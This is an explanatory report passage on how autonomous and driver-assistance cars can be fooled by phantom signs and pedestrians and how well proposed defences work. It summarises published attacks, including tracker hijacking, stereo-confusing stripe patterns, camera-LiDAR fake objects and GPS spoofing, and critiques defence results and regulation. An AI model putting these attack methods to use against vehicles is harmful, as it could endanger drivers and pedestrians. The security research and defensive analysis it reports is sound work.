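GhostBusters works from one camera and at most two consecutive frames. A car can gather more evidence by following an object for longer, comparing the camera's detections with LiDAR or radar, or looking up signs on a map. Researchers have also proposed road signs that carry a digital signature. Each of these checks takes time, requires new equipment, or makes the car wrongly reject some real objects.

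### Waiting for an image to last

A simple defence against split-second phantoms is to ignore an object until the camera has detected it for some minimum time. Trackers already wait a few frames to remove random errors. The Tesla in the Ben-Gurion group's tests accepted every sign that lasted longer than 0.416 seconds, so an added filter would have to wait at least that long to make much difference. At 100 km/h, this uses

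27.8 m/s × 0.416 s = 11.6 m

of road. A car braking at 8 metres per second squared needs 48 metres to stop from that speed. If a pedestrian steps out 48 metres ahead, a car that brakes immediately stops just in time, but one that first waits 0.416 seconds hits the pedestrian at about 49 km/h.

Signs usually allow more time. A car at 50 km/h needs 28 metres to stop if it brakes at a gentler 3.4 metres per second squared. If it first detects a stop sign from 60 metres away, it can wait 2.3 seconds before braking. A manufacturer could therefore set a long wait for signs and a short one for people, but the short wait would do little against phantom pedestrians.

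A stop sign shown for half a second, like the one in the television advertisement, would pass a 0.416-second filter but not a one-second filter. The attacker could show the sign for longer, but drivers would be more likely to notice it. Printed signs and projections that stay on would pass any such filter.

A phantom that passes the filter can keep affecting the car after the image disappears. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) found that commercial sign-recognition systems commonly store a sign's type and location until the car has passed it.

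Some computed patterns, unlike an ordinary picture of a stop sign, can get around a minimum detection time for new objects. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (2019) presents an attack that takes over the tracker's existing record of a real object, so the minimum time does not apply. The attack needs to fool the detector in only two or three frames on average, and the false object can then stay in the tracker for 60 frames.

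### Whether an object moves like its class

PercepGuard checks an object's movement as well as its appearance. It looks for contradictions between the object's class and its track, the sequence of boxes that the tracker has linked together. Man, Muller and colleagues describe the system in *That Person Moves Like A Car* (2023). Three of them had previously worked on GhostImage.

Four numbers describe each box: the two coordinates of its centre, its height and its width. A recurrent neural network, which updates a running summary with every new box, predicts the object's class from these numbers alone. If its prediction differs from the object detector's label, PercepGuard raises an alarm. For example, a pattern on the back of a car might make the detector label the car a person. But at 40 mph, the box around a car ahead stays near the middle of the image, while the box around a person by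 the road would grow and move towards the edge.

Man and colleagues trained PercepGuard's network on bikes, buses, cars, pedestrians and trucks from BDD100K, a public collection of American driving videos. PercepGuard raised false alarms for 5% of normal objects, or about 50 on a trip in which the car tracks 1,000 objects. The researchers therefore recommend that it report an anomaly to the car's planner instead of making the planner ignore the object.

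The researchers found that their network needs only five frames, which they convert to 0.17 seconds at 30 frames a second. But the BDD100K videos they used have five frames a second, so five frames cover about a second of driving. A network trained on boxes that far apart might not work on boxes a thirtieth of a second apart, because objects move only a sixth as far between frames. If it needs the full second, a car at 100 km/h travels 28 metres before the check is complete, compared with under 5 metres in 0.17 seconds.

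PercepGuard is one of the few defences tested from a moving car on plain pictures of false objects. Man and colleagues showed the pictures on a 40-inch monitor mounted on the back of a pickup truck, which they followed in a second vehicle with a dashcam. In other runs, a projector on the second vehicle's dashboard cast the pictures onto the truck. The version of PercepGuard they tested also used the second vehicle's speed.

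| Picture | Device | Accepted by the object detector | Accepted pictures that PercepGuard caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Monitor | 63.2% | 83.3% |
| Person | Projector | 58.8% | 100% |
| Stop sign | Monitor | 40.0% | 100% |
| Stop sign | Projector | 20.0% | 100% |

PercepGuard caught 43 of 45 attacks when computed patterns are counted as well. Both misses were pictures of people shown on the monitor while the vehicles moved at 2 mph, a normal speed for a pedestrian. The table row with those two misses has a detection rate of 83.3%, which implies 12 attempts and a 95% confidence interval of about 52% to 98%.

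The signs were easy to reject because they moved with the truck, and real stop signs stay still. The same check could catch the altered lottery advertisement on the back of a moving vehicle. It would probably accept a stop sign on a roadside billboard or a speed limit projected onto a building, since neither moves. Man and colleagues designed PercepGuard for real objects that the detector misclassifies, and say only that it can "potentially" detect objects created from nothing.

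The result for a pedestrian projected onto the road is harder to predict. The figure stays still, as a real person might, but its proportions change as the vehicle approaches, like those of the painted car. A network that tracks the height and width of the bounding box might detect that change, but the tests did not include such a figure.

PercepGuard was weaker against computed patterns designed to fool both it and the object detector. Its detection rate fell to 86% for the largest patches, and to 42% when the simulated attacker could project onto more than half of the image. When the network also received the car's speed and its speed relative to the object, the rates were 99% and 97%. But the lower rates come from real videos and the higher ones from the CARLA simulator, so the extra information may not account for the whole improvement.

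Other groups report less favourable results. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023) tested PercepGuard on 147 sequences in which cars had been misclassified as pedestrians. It reports an F1 score of 0.781, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. A 99% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate would give about 0.97 on equal numbers of attacked and normal sequences. *FlyTrap* (2025), a study of attacks on cameras that follow a chosen target, reports that PercepGuard detected its adaptive attack only 2.8% of the time. That is below the 5% false-alarm rate for normal objects, so an alarm was no evidence of an attack.

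### Checking parts, size and context

Later detectors check more than the movement of a bounding box. *VOGUES* (2024) tracks the parts of an object over time and reports an average detection rate of 96.78% with 3.29% false alarms. A good picture of a person also has a head, arms and legs in the right places, so only movement is likely to distinguish it from a real person, and a real person waiting at a kerb may hardly move either.

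*PhySense* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2024) combines an object's size, texture and movement with its relations to other objects, such as one car following another. It estimates each object's 3D position and calculates which set of labels best fits the whole scene. It detected over 99% of misclassified objects in recorded and simulated data. Yu and colleagues also drove a Tesla Model 3 for 8.6 hours, with slightly worse results because objects sometimes hid one another. They used printed, displayed and projected patterns that changed the label of a real object, so the system could still check that object's size and movement. A phantom on a wall has no real object behind it to check.

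In August 2026, Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, proposed comparing two networks that process the same image. One draws boxes around objects and the other marks each object's exact outline. If they report N₁ and N₂ objects, and M of these match in place and label, the consistency score simplifies to

C = 2M / (N₁ + N₂)

A low score indicates an attack. On 1,000 BDD100K images with computed digital changes, the best pair of networks had an AUC of 99.9%, and every pair had an AUC above 85%.

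This check could miss a plain phantom. Suppose the networks report 10 and 8 objects, of which 6 match, for a score of 12/18 = 0.67. If both also detect a projected pedestrian, the score rises to 14/20 = 0.70, so the image looks slightly more normal because both networks made the same mistake. Chen and colleagues also detected a physical patch that made the object detector miss traffic signs, but that patch made the networks disagree, and a convincing picture might not.

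Vision-language models, which can describe and reason about images in words, might recognise that a stop sign is part of an advertisement. In *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o classified a stop sign on a billboard as normal. Its explanation correctly described the billboard as a safety reminder but left out the possibility that a car might stop for it. GPT-4o is now several generations old, and newer models may do better. *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?* (2025) uses the same kind of billboard as an example, describes simple prompting as unreliable, and proposes instead a smaller model trained on labels that people have checked.

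*Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that monitors what the car does instead of the object it detects. A model predicts a suitable action from video that ends before the outcome, and the system compares this prediction with the car's actual movement. Stopping on an open road for a sign in an advertisement would be a mismatch. On 235 computer-generated clips, the system detected 77.3% of anomalies and wrongly flagged 12% of normal behaviour. These figures combine many kinds of unusual scene, so they are not a detection rate for displayed signs. The check works only after the car has started to act, so it could shorten a false stop but not prevent one.

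### What LiDAR can contradict

LiDAR works well for detecting that a pedestrian is only a projection on the road. For a camera 1.4 metres above the road, a flat figure must stretch 25 metres along the surface to look 1 metre tall and 10 metres away. LiDAR would measure distances from 10 metres at the figure's feet to 35 metres at its head, whereas all of a real person would be about 10 metres away. A figure projected onto a wall would be as flat as the wall, while a person standing in front of it would stick out by at least several centimetres.

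A missing radar detection is weaker evidence because radar has trouble detecting people who are standing still. Whether the Tesla's sensors disagreed about the projected pedestrian remains unresolved.

Neither sensor can reject a sign for being flat, because real signs are flat too. A billboard is also a solid object that reflects both laser light and radar. LiDAR can still help by measuring the distance, which makes it possible to calculate the sign's real size:

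H = Z × h / f

For the half-sized picture in the pinhole example at the start, LiDAR would measure a distance of 12.5 metres. That makes the sign 12.5 × 30 / 1,000 = 0.375 metres high, too small for a standard stop sign. This size check would reject both the smallest signs that fooled the Mobileye unit and a 1.4-metre sign on a large billboard. An attacker could get past the check by projecting the sign at the standard size.

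LiDAR might also show whether the sign has edges of its own or is part of a larger surface, but a real sign fixed to a wall could fail that test.

How the software combines the sensors matters as much as which sensors the car has. In *VaLID* (2024), LiDAR proposes the objects and a small network uses the camera's detections to accept or reject each one, so a pedestrian projected onto an empty road would normally never become a candidate. But the camera cannot add a real pedestrian the LiDAR missed, and the car still depends on its camera to read signs.

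LiDAR can also detect objects where there are none. A mirror can reflect its pulses onto a real object, which the sensor then places behind the mirror. *MirrorGuard* (2026) tested a filter for these false objects. On nine real recordings, the filter removed 96.31% of the laser returns from false objects. In two normal drives, it removed none of the 64,006 returns at object height along the car's path.

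### Stripes that mislead stereo cameras

A stereo camera also measures depth, so it should normally place a projected pedestrian on the road surface. But its software must match each point in one image with the same point in the other, and repeated patterns can cause false matches. *DepthVanish* (2025) explains that when a pattern repeats every p pixels, shifts of s, s + p and s − p between the images fit almost equally well.

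If two cameras are 12 cm apart and each has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an object 12 metres away shifts by 1,000 × 0.12 / 12 = 10 pixels between their images. If the object has stripes that repeat every 6 cm, or 5 pixels in each image, the software might match the wrong stripes. A match at 15 pixels would give a distance of 8 metres, and a match at 5 pixels would give 24 metres.

Researchers led by Sara Rampazzi exploited this weakness by projecting a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a car, according to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026). The perception system placed part of the car closer than it was, an error large enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. A railing or fence can cause the same kind of error without an attacker.

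The pattern on the car shows that projected light can interfere with a depth check as well as with recognition. It is not a phantom, since the car exists and only its measured distance is wrong. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) describes the opposite effect, in which a computed texture blends a vehicle or a model of a person into the background of the depth map.

Not every repeated pattern fools the software. In *DepthVanish*, the software placed a simple repeated patch at 7.1 metres when it was 7 metres away, perhaps because it could match the patch's unique borders. The University of Florida says that a small, carefully placed pattern can be enough, but its announcement gives no success rates. To defend traditional stereo software, Rampazzi's team added a step that recognises repeated patterns and prevents wrong matches. They defended neural networks by changing the models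 themselves.

### False objects in both camera and LiDAR data

An attacker who can deceive two sensors at once might make each appear to confirm the other's false detection. Khan and Hasan simulated such an attack in *Cross-Modal Phantom* (April 2026), using KITTI, a public set of recordings from a car with cameras and LiDAR. They added a picture of a car or pedestrian to each camera image and a matching cluster of points to the LiDAR data, placing the false objects 20 to 40 metres ahead.

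They gave the altered data to a system built on PointPillars, an object detector. They counted an attack as successful if the system reported the right type of object in the intended place with a score above 0.5. Attacks succeeded in 176 of 200 scenes with a false car and 166 of 200 with a false pedestrian, or 85.5% overall.

The result does not show that the two sensors confirmed each other. Standard PointPillars detects objects from LiDAR points alone. Khan and Hasan describe first attaching information from the camera image to each point, but they do not specify which network extracted that information in their experiment. One of their illustrations shows the system detecting a false pedestrian after they inserted only the point cluster. If the points alone succeed 85% of the time, the matching image contributes almost nothing.

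Three more runs over the same 400 scenes, which the paper does not report, could isolate the camera's contribution: one with only the pictures, one with only the points, and one with the pictures in the wrong places. A much lower success rate in all three would show that agreement between the sensors mattered.

The false objects were also unusually realistic, because Khan and Hasan copied them from KITTI's training scenes. A detector trained on KITTI may have been trained on the same clusters. Even so, the pedestrians' median confidence score was only 0.56, so a threshold of 0.6 would eliminate at least half of the successes and reduce the success rate to 41.5% or less.

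The experiment did not involve projecting light or injecting laser signals. On a road, an attacker would have to keep both false objects in the same place while the car moved, and deliver them within tens of milliseconds of each other. The 85.5% success rate therefore applies only if both deceptions work perfectly.

### Sign maps

A car could use a map of real signs to reject a stop sign on a billboard, even if none of its sensors could distinguish it from a real one. In their 2019 study of the Mobileye unit, Nassi and colleagues proposed building such a map from drivers' reports through a navigation app such as Waze. They note that the map would need an internet connection and would be vulnerable to hacking and false location signals.

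An outdated map can cause a car to ignore real signs. If 1 in 200 real signs is missing from the map, a car that passes 300 real signs a day and rejects every unmapped one will ignore 1.5 of them daily on average. The missing signs would often be temporary ones at roadworks or accidents, where ignoring a lower speed limit is especially dangerous.

A car could respond to unmapped signs according to the risk. It might ignore one that raises the speed limit, slow gently for one that lowers it, and ask the driver about an unexpected stop sign. This would protect road workers better than rejecting every unmapped sign, but a phantom sign could still slow the car.

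Drivers' reports could also add phantom signs to the map. A stop sign that flashes for half a second would fool few cars, and a rule requiring many reports over several days would probably exclude it. The printed billboard that repeatedly stopped Weedman's Tesla could fool every susceptible car that passed, producing matching reports that could satisfy such a rule.

The map is useful only if the car's estimated position is accurate. False GPS signals could make a phantom appear to match a real sign elsewhere, or make a real sign look unmapped so that the car ignores it. Comparing GPS with other sensors makes this harder but not impossible. *The Ghost Navigator* (2025) tested GPS spoofing on two driving systems that combine several sensors to find their position, and found them especially vulnerable during acceleration and steady high-speed driving.

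### Signs with a digital signature

Nassi and colleagues considered a QR code on each road sign the most effective defence. The code would contain the sign's type, its coordinates and a digital signature. A road authority would create the signature with a secret key, and cars would check it with a public one. Changing a 30 to a 90 in the code would make the signature invalid. An attacker could copy a valid code onto a phantom elsewhere, but its coordinates wouldn't match the car's location unless the attacker falsified that too.

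The code would have to be large or the camera very sharp. A common type of signature is 64 bytes long. With the sign's type and coordinates, it fits in a QR code of 37 × 37 squares. If the camera needs two pixels per square, the code must be 74 pixels wide in the image. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a code 30 cm wide would reach that size only 4 metres away:

Z = 1,000 × 0.30 / 74 ≈ 4 m

A camera would need a focal length of about 4,400 pixels to read the same code from 18 metres, the simulated car's stopping distance at 25 mph. A car could store codes from earlier trips, but this would not help with new signs.

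Nassi and colleagues expected that authorities could introduce the codes fairly quickly. But cars would have to obey signs without codes until almost every real sign had one, and until then an attacker could project a sign without a code. Road crews would also need a way to issue codes for temporary signs, preferably with an expiry date so that nobody could reuse an old code at the same place. The codes would not protect against phantom pedestrians.

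### Messages from vehicles and roadside equipment

Radio transmitters at traffic lights and signs could send the same information, so the camera wouldn't have to read a small code. This would remove the distance problem but require power, maintenance and compatible cars. Nassi and colleagues note that attackers could jam the signals, hack the transmitters or imitate them. Signed messages make imitation harder, but a car that treats a missing message as proof of a phantom would ignore real signs whenever the radio failed.

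Messages between vehicles could help identify a projected pedestrian, because a projected figure that looks upright from one position looks stretched from another. A second car might detect no person there and report that the road is clear. But the cars would also disagree about a real pedestrian if a parked van blocked the second car's view, and on a quiet road there may be no second car.

A signature can confirm which car sent a message, but not that its camera was right. Some systems therefore compare reports and give less weight to a car whose reports conflict with the rest. *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception* (2026) describes how an attacker with full knowledge of such a system could place physical objects that distort one honest car's LiDAR perception. The other cars then treat that car as the source of the error and may exclude its reports, including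 correct ones. With phantoms, if several cars approach from a direction in which the image looks real, the same rule could discount the one car whose angle shows that it is fake.

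## Whether cars now on sale are exposed

The Ben-Gurion group tested one Mobileye unit and two generations of Tesla hardware, all available by 2020. Since then, Tesla has removed two kinds of sensor and rewritten much of its driving software, and Mobileye is leaving the aftermarket business that the tested unit belonged to. The results apply to newer cars only if those cars still have the same weakness, and the companies' replies give little evidence either way.

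### What Mobileye and Tesla replied

The researchers were in contact with both companies from early May to October 2019, according to Threatpost, through programmes that reward outsiders for reporting security flaws. In a conference call with Ars Technica in mid-2019, Mobileye's executives denied that the drone test was spoofing, a term they reserved for inputs that a person would not be expected to recognise as an attack. That definition covers a computed pattern that looks like dirt on a sign, but not a speed limit projected onto a building.

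This argument is stronger for a device that only warns than for a car that brakes by itself. Split-second phantoms may also meet Mobileye's own definition, because a driver who does not notice a sign shown for 125 milliseconds cannot recognise it as an attack.

Most of the evidence is against the related argument that the camera does no worse than a driver because a projected sign would mislead a person too. Moiseev lists distorted perspective, uneven edges, unnatural colours and extreme contrast as oddities that let people easily tell projected images from real objects. *How a $300 projector can fool Tesla's Autopilot* takes a similar view of most of the group's images but adds that some of the techniques could confuse human drivers. Projected lane lines are the most likely to do so, because a driver on a dark, unfamiliar road has little else to follow.

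Mobileye's executives also told Ars Technica that the same level of image recognition would be enough for semi-autonomous vehicles, which could use conflicting inputs such as GPS to limit the effect of false images. GPS gives only a position, so the car would also need a map of the real signs.

Tesla first replied that it could not comment on a car with a manually changed configuration, Threatpost reported on 3 February 2020. The objection concerned an experimental stop-sign function, and the researchers said that Tesla had removed the experimental code from its firmware. In March 2020, however, Tesla began sending owners in its early-access programme an update that made their cars stop for signs, according to Electrek (2020). By June the function was in the owner's manual, as CleanTechnica's *Tesla Traffic Light & Stop Sign Control Manual Updated* (2020) reports. The function was therefore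 no longer only experimental when WIRED described the television test on 11 October 2020.

In its second reply, an email in early October 2020, Tesla reminded the researchers that Autopilot requires an attentive driver. Neither company answered WIRED's request for comment, according to the article reprinted by Ben-Gurion University. Tesla had given Ars Technica no comment on the record in January, and neither company had replied to Threatpost by publication. None of these accounts includes a statement from either company that it had changed its software to reject phantoms.

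### Teslas without radar or ultrasonic sensors

Tesla stopped fitting radar to the Model 3 and Model Y in May 2021 and to the Model S and Model X in mid-February 2022 (Nedelea, *After Model 3, Y Tesla Removes Radar From Model S, X*, 2022). In October 2022, Tesla announced that it would also drop the ultrasonic sensors (Electrek, *Tesla announces it's moving away from ultrasonic sensors*, 2022). An occupancy network, which uses camera images to estimate which parts of the space around the car are filled, replaced the ultrasonic sensors.

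New Teslas have no radar, so they have no long-range sensor besides their cameras to check whether a projected pedestrian is real. The lack of radar may matter little, since the Model X had it and still slowed in 2020. The occupancy network, which estimates which parts of the space around the car are filled, could partly compensate, because a figure projected onto the road fills no space. But the network uses the same camera images as the rest of the software, so an image that misleads one may also mislead the other. The network also offers little protection against a stop sign on a billboard, because the billboard is a solid object.

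Charlie Miller, then in charge of autonomous vehicle security at the robotaxi company Cruise, told WIRED that LiDAR "would not have been susceptible to this type of attack". His argument applies better to projected pedestrians than to projected signs, because a car still has to read signs with a camera. The Ben-Gurion group did not test any vehicle with LiDAR.

Maps are a weaker safeguard than Mobileye's reply implied. Tesla's current manual describes Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control as a beta feature that uses the forward-facing cameras in addition to GPS data. In the Model Y manual, Tesla warns that even the latest map data does not include every stop sign, so the function "relies heavily" on the cameras. A car that must stop at unmapped signs cannot reject a sign because the map lacks it. Speed limits are easier to check, because a car has reason to doubt a sign that reads 90 if its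 map gives 30 km/h for the street.

Tesla's most advanced driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), has changed even more than the sensors. Version 15 began reaching customers on 21 November 2026. Its release notes describe an upgrade to "every part of the end-to-end driving network" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *Tesla Rolls Out FSD v15 With a 25x Safety Claim*). Such a network learns, as a single system, to turn camera images into driving decisions, and it need not produce a labelled stop sign for a separate planner.

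This could help if the training videos show people driving past stop signs in advertisements, because the network could learn that drivers ignore those signs. But videos of ordinary traffic probably include few projected pedestrians. The design could also make a detector like GhostBusters harder to add, since GhostBusters checks each labelled sign before the planner receives it.

Tesla says version 15 cuts critical interventions, in which the driver has to step in, by a factor of 25. Nedelea points out in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* that Tesla does not give the baseline. Faisal cites Electrek's estimate of about 50,000 miles between such interventions, which would put the earlier figure at about 2,000. Neither the factor of 25 nor the mileage estimate measures resistance to phantoms. If cars met one phantom in every million miles, a system that mistook every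 one for a real object could still average 50,000 miles between interventions.

Mobileye now sells mainly to manufacturers, who build its chips and software into new cars. Some of these systems can compare the camera's output with a map that Mobileye compiles from data sent by customers' cars. This comparison could expose a false speed limit on a well-travelled road. The Ben-Gurion group's Mobileye tests all used the 630 PRO, so they don't measure how much the map or Mobileye's newer image recognition helps.

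### Recent tests with solid dummies and flat pictures

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (October 2026) reports an independent test of Tesla's FSD by researchers at Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track. They put a dummy vehicle and a dummy child on low robotic platforms that a car can drive over safely. The dummy vehicle turned left across the Tesla's path, and the dummy child crossed the road away from a crosswalk. The Tesla, which drove at 20 mph when unobstructed, passed all ten cases. With only ten cases, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

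These tests checked whether the car responds to solid objects. A phantom test could repeat them with a projected child at the same place and speed. A car would have to pass both tests, because software that ignored every child would pass the phantom test.

*Fail2Drive* (2026), a benchmark for research driving models, includes a test in the CARLA simulator of whether a car ignores a picture on an advertisement or bus stop. The picture shows either a red light or a walking child at one of two sizes. A matching scene without the picture shows how the car normally drives there. The drives at a painted wall compared real Teslas of different generations, but they tested whether a car notices an obstacle rather than ignores a false one.

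### Printed attacks on four production cars

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2025, reports the broadest test of sign recognition in cars on sale. Ningfei Wang and colleagues, most of them at the University of California, Irvine, borrowed or rented four cars from a list of five models: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. Under an agreement with the manufacturers, they did not reveal which four they tested or which result belonged to which car.

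The attacks were printed stickers with patterns computed to stop the car from detecting a real sign. Wang and colleagues recreated three published methods and computed each pattern on two research detectors, because they had no access to the cars' software. They tested the patterns on a stop sign and a 25 mph speed-limit sign, driving each car towards the signs at 5 mph in afternoon sun on the roof of a parking structure. Each row of the table covers 18 runs, three per combination.

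| Car and sign | Runs in which the attack hid the sign | Car remembered a sign after 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1, stop | 0 of 18 | No |
| Car 2, stop | 6 of 18 | Yes |
| Car 2, speed limit | 0 of 18 | Yes |
| Car 3, speed limit | 0 of 18 | Yes |
| Car 4, speed limit | 0 of 18 | Yes |

Two of the 30 combinations worked, both in the stop sign tests of car 2, and each succeeded in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' tests of attacks carried over from one system to another. Three failures do not show that an attack can't work, since one that worked 60% of the time would still fail every run in about 6% of three-run tests.

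The sample is also narrow. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate includes every car sold by five brands, though they tested one model from each of four of them. Without Toyota, the largest of the five, the share would be about 19%.

None of these runs tested a false sign. But the four cars detected the unaltered signs every time, on a roof where, as Wang and colleagues point out, no map could have listed them. The unusual place and the missing map entry did not make any of the cars reject a sign, which is evidence against the idea that production cars already use such checks to exclude phantoms.

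### Why one detection can be enough

The last column of the table comes from a separate experiment on memory. Wang and colleagues showed a sign to a stationary car for one or three seconds, hid it for 20, 40 or 60 seconds, and then drove the car past the place where the sign had been. Three of the four cars still responded to the sign after it had been hidden for a minute. They had stored its type and location and cleared the record only when they passed that place. An ordinary tracker drops an object within about three seconds.

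Such memory makes a real sign hard to hide, because the attack has to work all the way to the sign. If the car detects the sign even briefly, it remembers it. For a false sign the reverse applies, and one successful stretch of the approach is enough. Wang and colleagues divide the approach into segments, each as long as the distance the car covers in the time it needs to store a sign. With a detection distance d, a speed v and a storage time t, the number of segments is

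m = d / (v × t)

If an attack succeeds in each segment with probability x, independently of the others, then

chance of hiding a real sign = xᵐ

chance of creating a false sign = 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ

With x = 0.5 and five segments, the attacker hides a real sign 3% of the time and creates a false one 97% of the time. A measure that averages over the approach would give 50% for both.

Wang and colleagues applied this correction to one published method that can either hide a real sign or make a false one appear. Before the correction, with full knowledge of the target network, the hiding attack worked in 87% of frames, about three times the rate of the false-sign attack. After the correction, the hiding attack succeeded 45% of the time and the false-sign attack 88%. When they used the patterns against other networks, the rates were 12% and 64%, respectively. They calculated these rates from outdoor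 measurements with research networks and printed patterns, not from observing cars stop for false signs.

The formula also suggests that the low speed in the parking-structure tests favoured the cars. Suppose a car can detect a sign from 30 metres and stores it in one second. At 25 mph the approach lasts 2.7 one-second segments, and an attack that works in 90% of segments hides the sign 75% of the time. At 5 mph the approach lasts 13.4 segments, and the success rate drops to 24%. Some of the attacks that failed on the roof might do better at normal speed.

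The model's weak point is its assumption of independence. If half of all cars always accept a certain printed stop sign and the other half never do, the overall chance stays at 50% no matter how many segments there are.

A half-second flash fits into a single segment, so memory gives it more chances to succeed only if the advertisement repeats. Memory does help a split-second attack by making its effect last. In the research simulator, a car braking from 25 mph is still going about 10 mph when the tracker drops a vanished sign. A car that stored the sign's location would keep braking and stop after 3.3 seconds.

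The Tesla that stopped for the television behaved as if it had such a memory. The sign was visible for half a second, but stopping from 20 km/h takes about 0.7 seconds even with hard braking. If the car was going at least that fast, it kept responding to the sign after it disappeared. A short tracker memory would explain this just as well as a stored location would.

The shortest display in the memory tests was one second, so it is unknown whether production cars would store a sign shown more briefly. Those tests also used a real sign beside a stationary car. A moving car has to estimate a sign's location from a changing image, and it could mistake a small picture on a screen for a sign farther away and store it at that location. The three cars that read speed limits did not show a new limit until they were passing the sign, so a driver might see a false limit appear well after the projection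 had gone.

A car that stores the signs it detects also needs a more accurate phantom detector, because accepting a false sign once is enough for the car to store it. GhostBusters missed 0.6% of phantoms on its own test set. If a phantom stays in view for 40 frames and the detector's errors are independent between frames, GhostBusters would accept it at least once in 21% of encounters. Requiring four accepted frames before the car stores a sign cuts this to about 0.01%, although a phantom that looks real in every frame would still be stored.

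### Phantom braking with no attacker

Phantom braking is unneeded braking by a driver-assistance system, usually with no phantom image near the road. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2022), which opened the official US inquiry into phantom braking in Teslas on 16 February 2022, lists 354 complaints and an estimated 416,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars. By the end, the inquiry covered 695,000 cars, and NHTSA and Tesla together had about 25,900 reports after removing duplicates.

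According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (29 June 2026), a car in a typical complaint slowed by 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at highway speed. That ranges from mild slowing to very hard braking, and is a much larger loss of speed than the 4 mph that the projected pedestrian caused. NHTSA identified no collisions. Drivers usually overrode the braking with the accelerator, and the cars did not stop completely or leave their lanes.

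Many of these braking events happened in sunshine, on faster roads with shadows across them, whereas the group's projections worked in darkness on closed roads. A shadow is flat, like a projection, and a car could conceivably mistake it for an obstacle, but the complaints do not establish that shadows caused the braking.

The inquiry offers some evidence about the removal of radar, since some of the behaviour in Tesla's data coincided with the change from combined radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021. Radar may have been suppressing some of the cameras' false alarms until then, which would mean the older software compared its sensors in some situations. Or the first camera-only software may have been immature. Tesla released updates aimed at the problem in February and March 2022, and incidents fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026.

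*U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (Reuters, 2 July 2026) reported that NHTSA closed the inquiry because of a "low demonstrated hazard to drivers". The regulator added that closing it did not rule out a safety defect. The fall in complaints is good evidence that ordinary false braking has become rarer, or at least that fewer owners report it, but it shows little about phantoms because hardly any of these drivers can have passed a projected pedestrian or an altered advertisement.

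### Evidence of deliberate attacks on the road

In early 2020 the Ben-Gurion researchers said that nobody had yet encountered phantom attacks in the wild, according to Threatpost. That statement is almost seven years old and does not cover the period since. The clearest cases on public roads described earlier, such as the billboard that repeatedly stopped Weedman's Tesla, were unintended effects of advertising. NHTSA's closing document on phantom braking does not mention deliberate images.

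A lack of reported attacks would not prove much. A driver whose car brakes for an image that lasts half a second would probably report phantom braking, and NHTSA's complaint figures could not distinguish attacks from other false braking. Confirming an attack would take a recording of the image, from a dashcam or the car's own cameras, and a log showing that the software reacted to it. A cluster of complaints from one spot would be a first clue, since an attacker's billboard stays in place while most false braking is spread across the road network.

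### What the rules require

UN Regulation 155, the main international rule on vehicle cybersecurity, applies in the European Union, Japan and some other countries but not in the United States. It requires manufacturers to run a certified system for managing cyber risks, to assess the risks to each type of vehicle and to reduce them. Its example threats include forged satellite-navigation signals, but it does not require a test of whether a car rejects a projected person or a road sign shown in an advertisement. A manufacturer could include phantoms in its risk assessment and still decide the risk is acceptable.

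ISO 21448, published in 2022, is a voluntary standard for hazards that arise when a system works as designed but its design is not good enough for the situation. A car that brakes for a stop sign printed on an ordinary billboard fits this description. The standard does not cover cybersecurity threats, which other documents address, so it would not apply if an attacker had put up the sign.

Phantoms can therefore go unaddressed under both approaches. Neither Mobileye nor the researchers classed them as security vulnerabilities, so a security team could leave them to the engineers responsible for safe design. Those engineers could treat a deliberate projection as an attack and leave it to the security team.

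A common test would make it harder for both teams to pass the problem on. Gupta and Passerone (2026) survey attacks on vehicle cameras, including phantoms shown on electronic displays, in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*. They also outline datasets, measures and procedures for standardised testing, but present this as future research, not as a test that manufacturers already use. Ars Technica suggested in 2020 that lawmakers could also act against attackers by regulating drones and projectors, much as they had regulated laser pointers. Such a law might deter pranks, but it would not prevent a car from stopping for a lawful advertisement.
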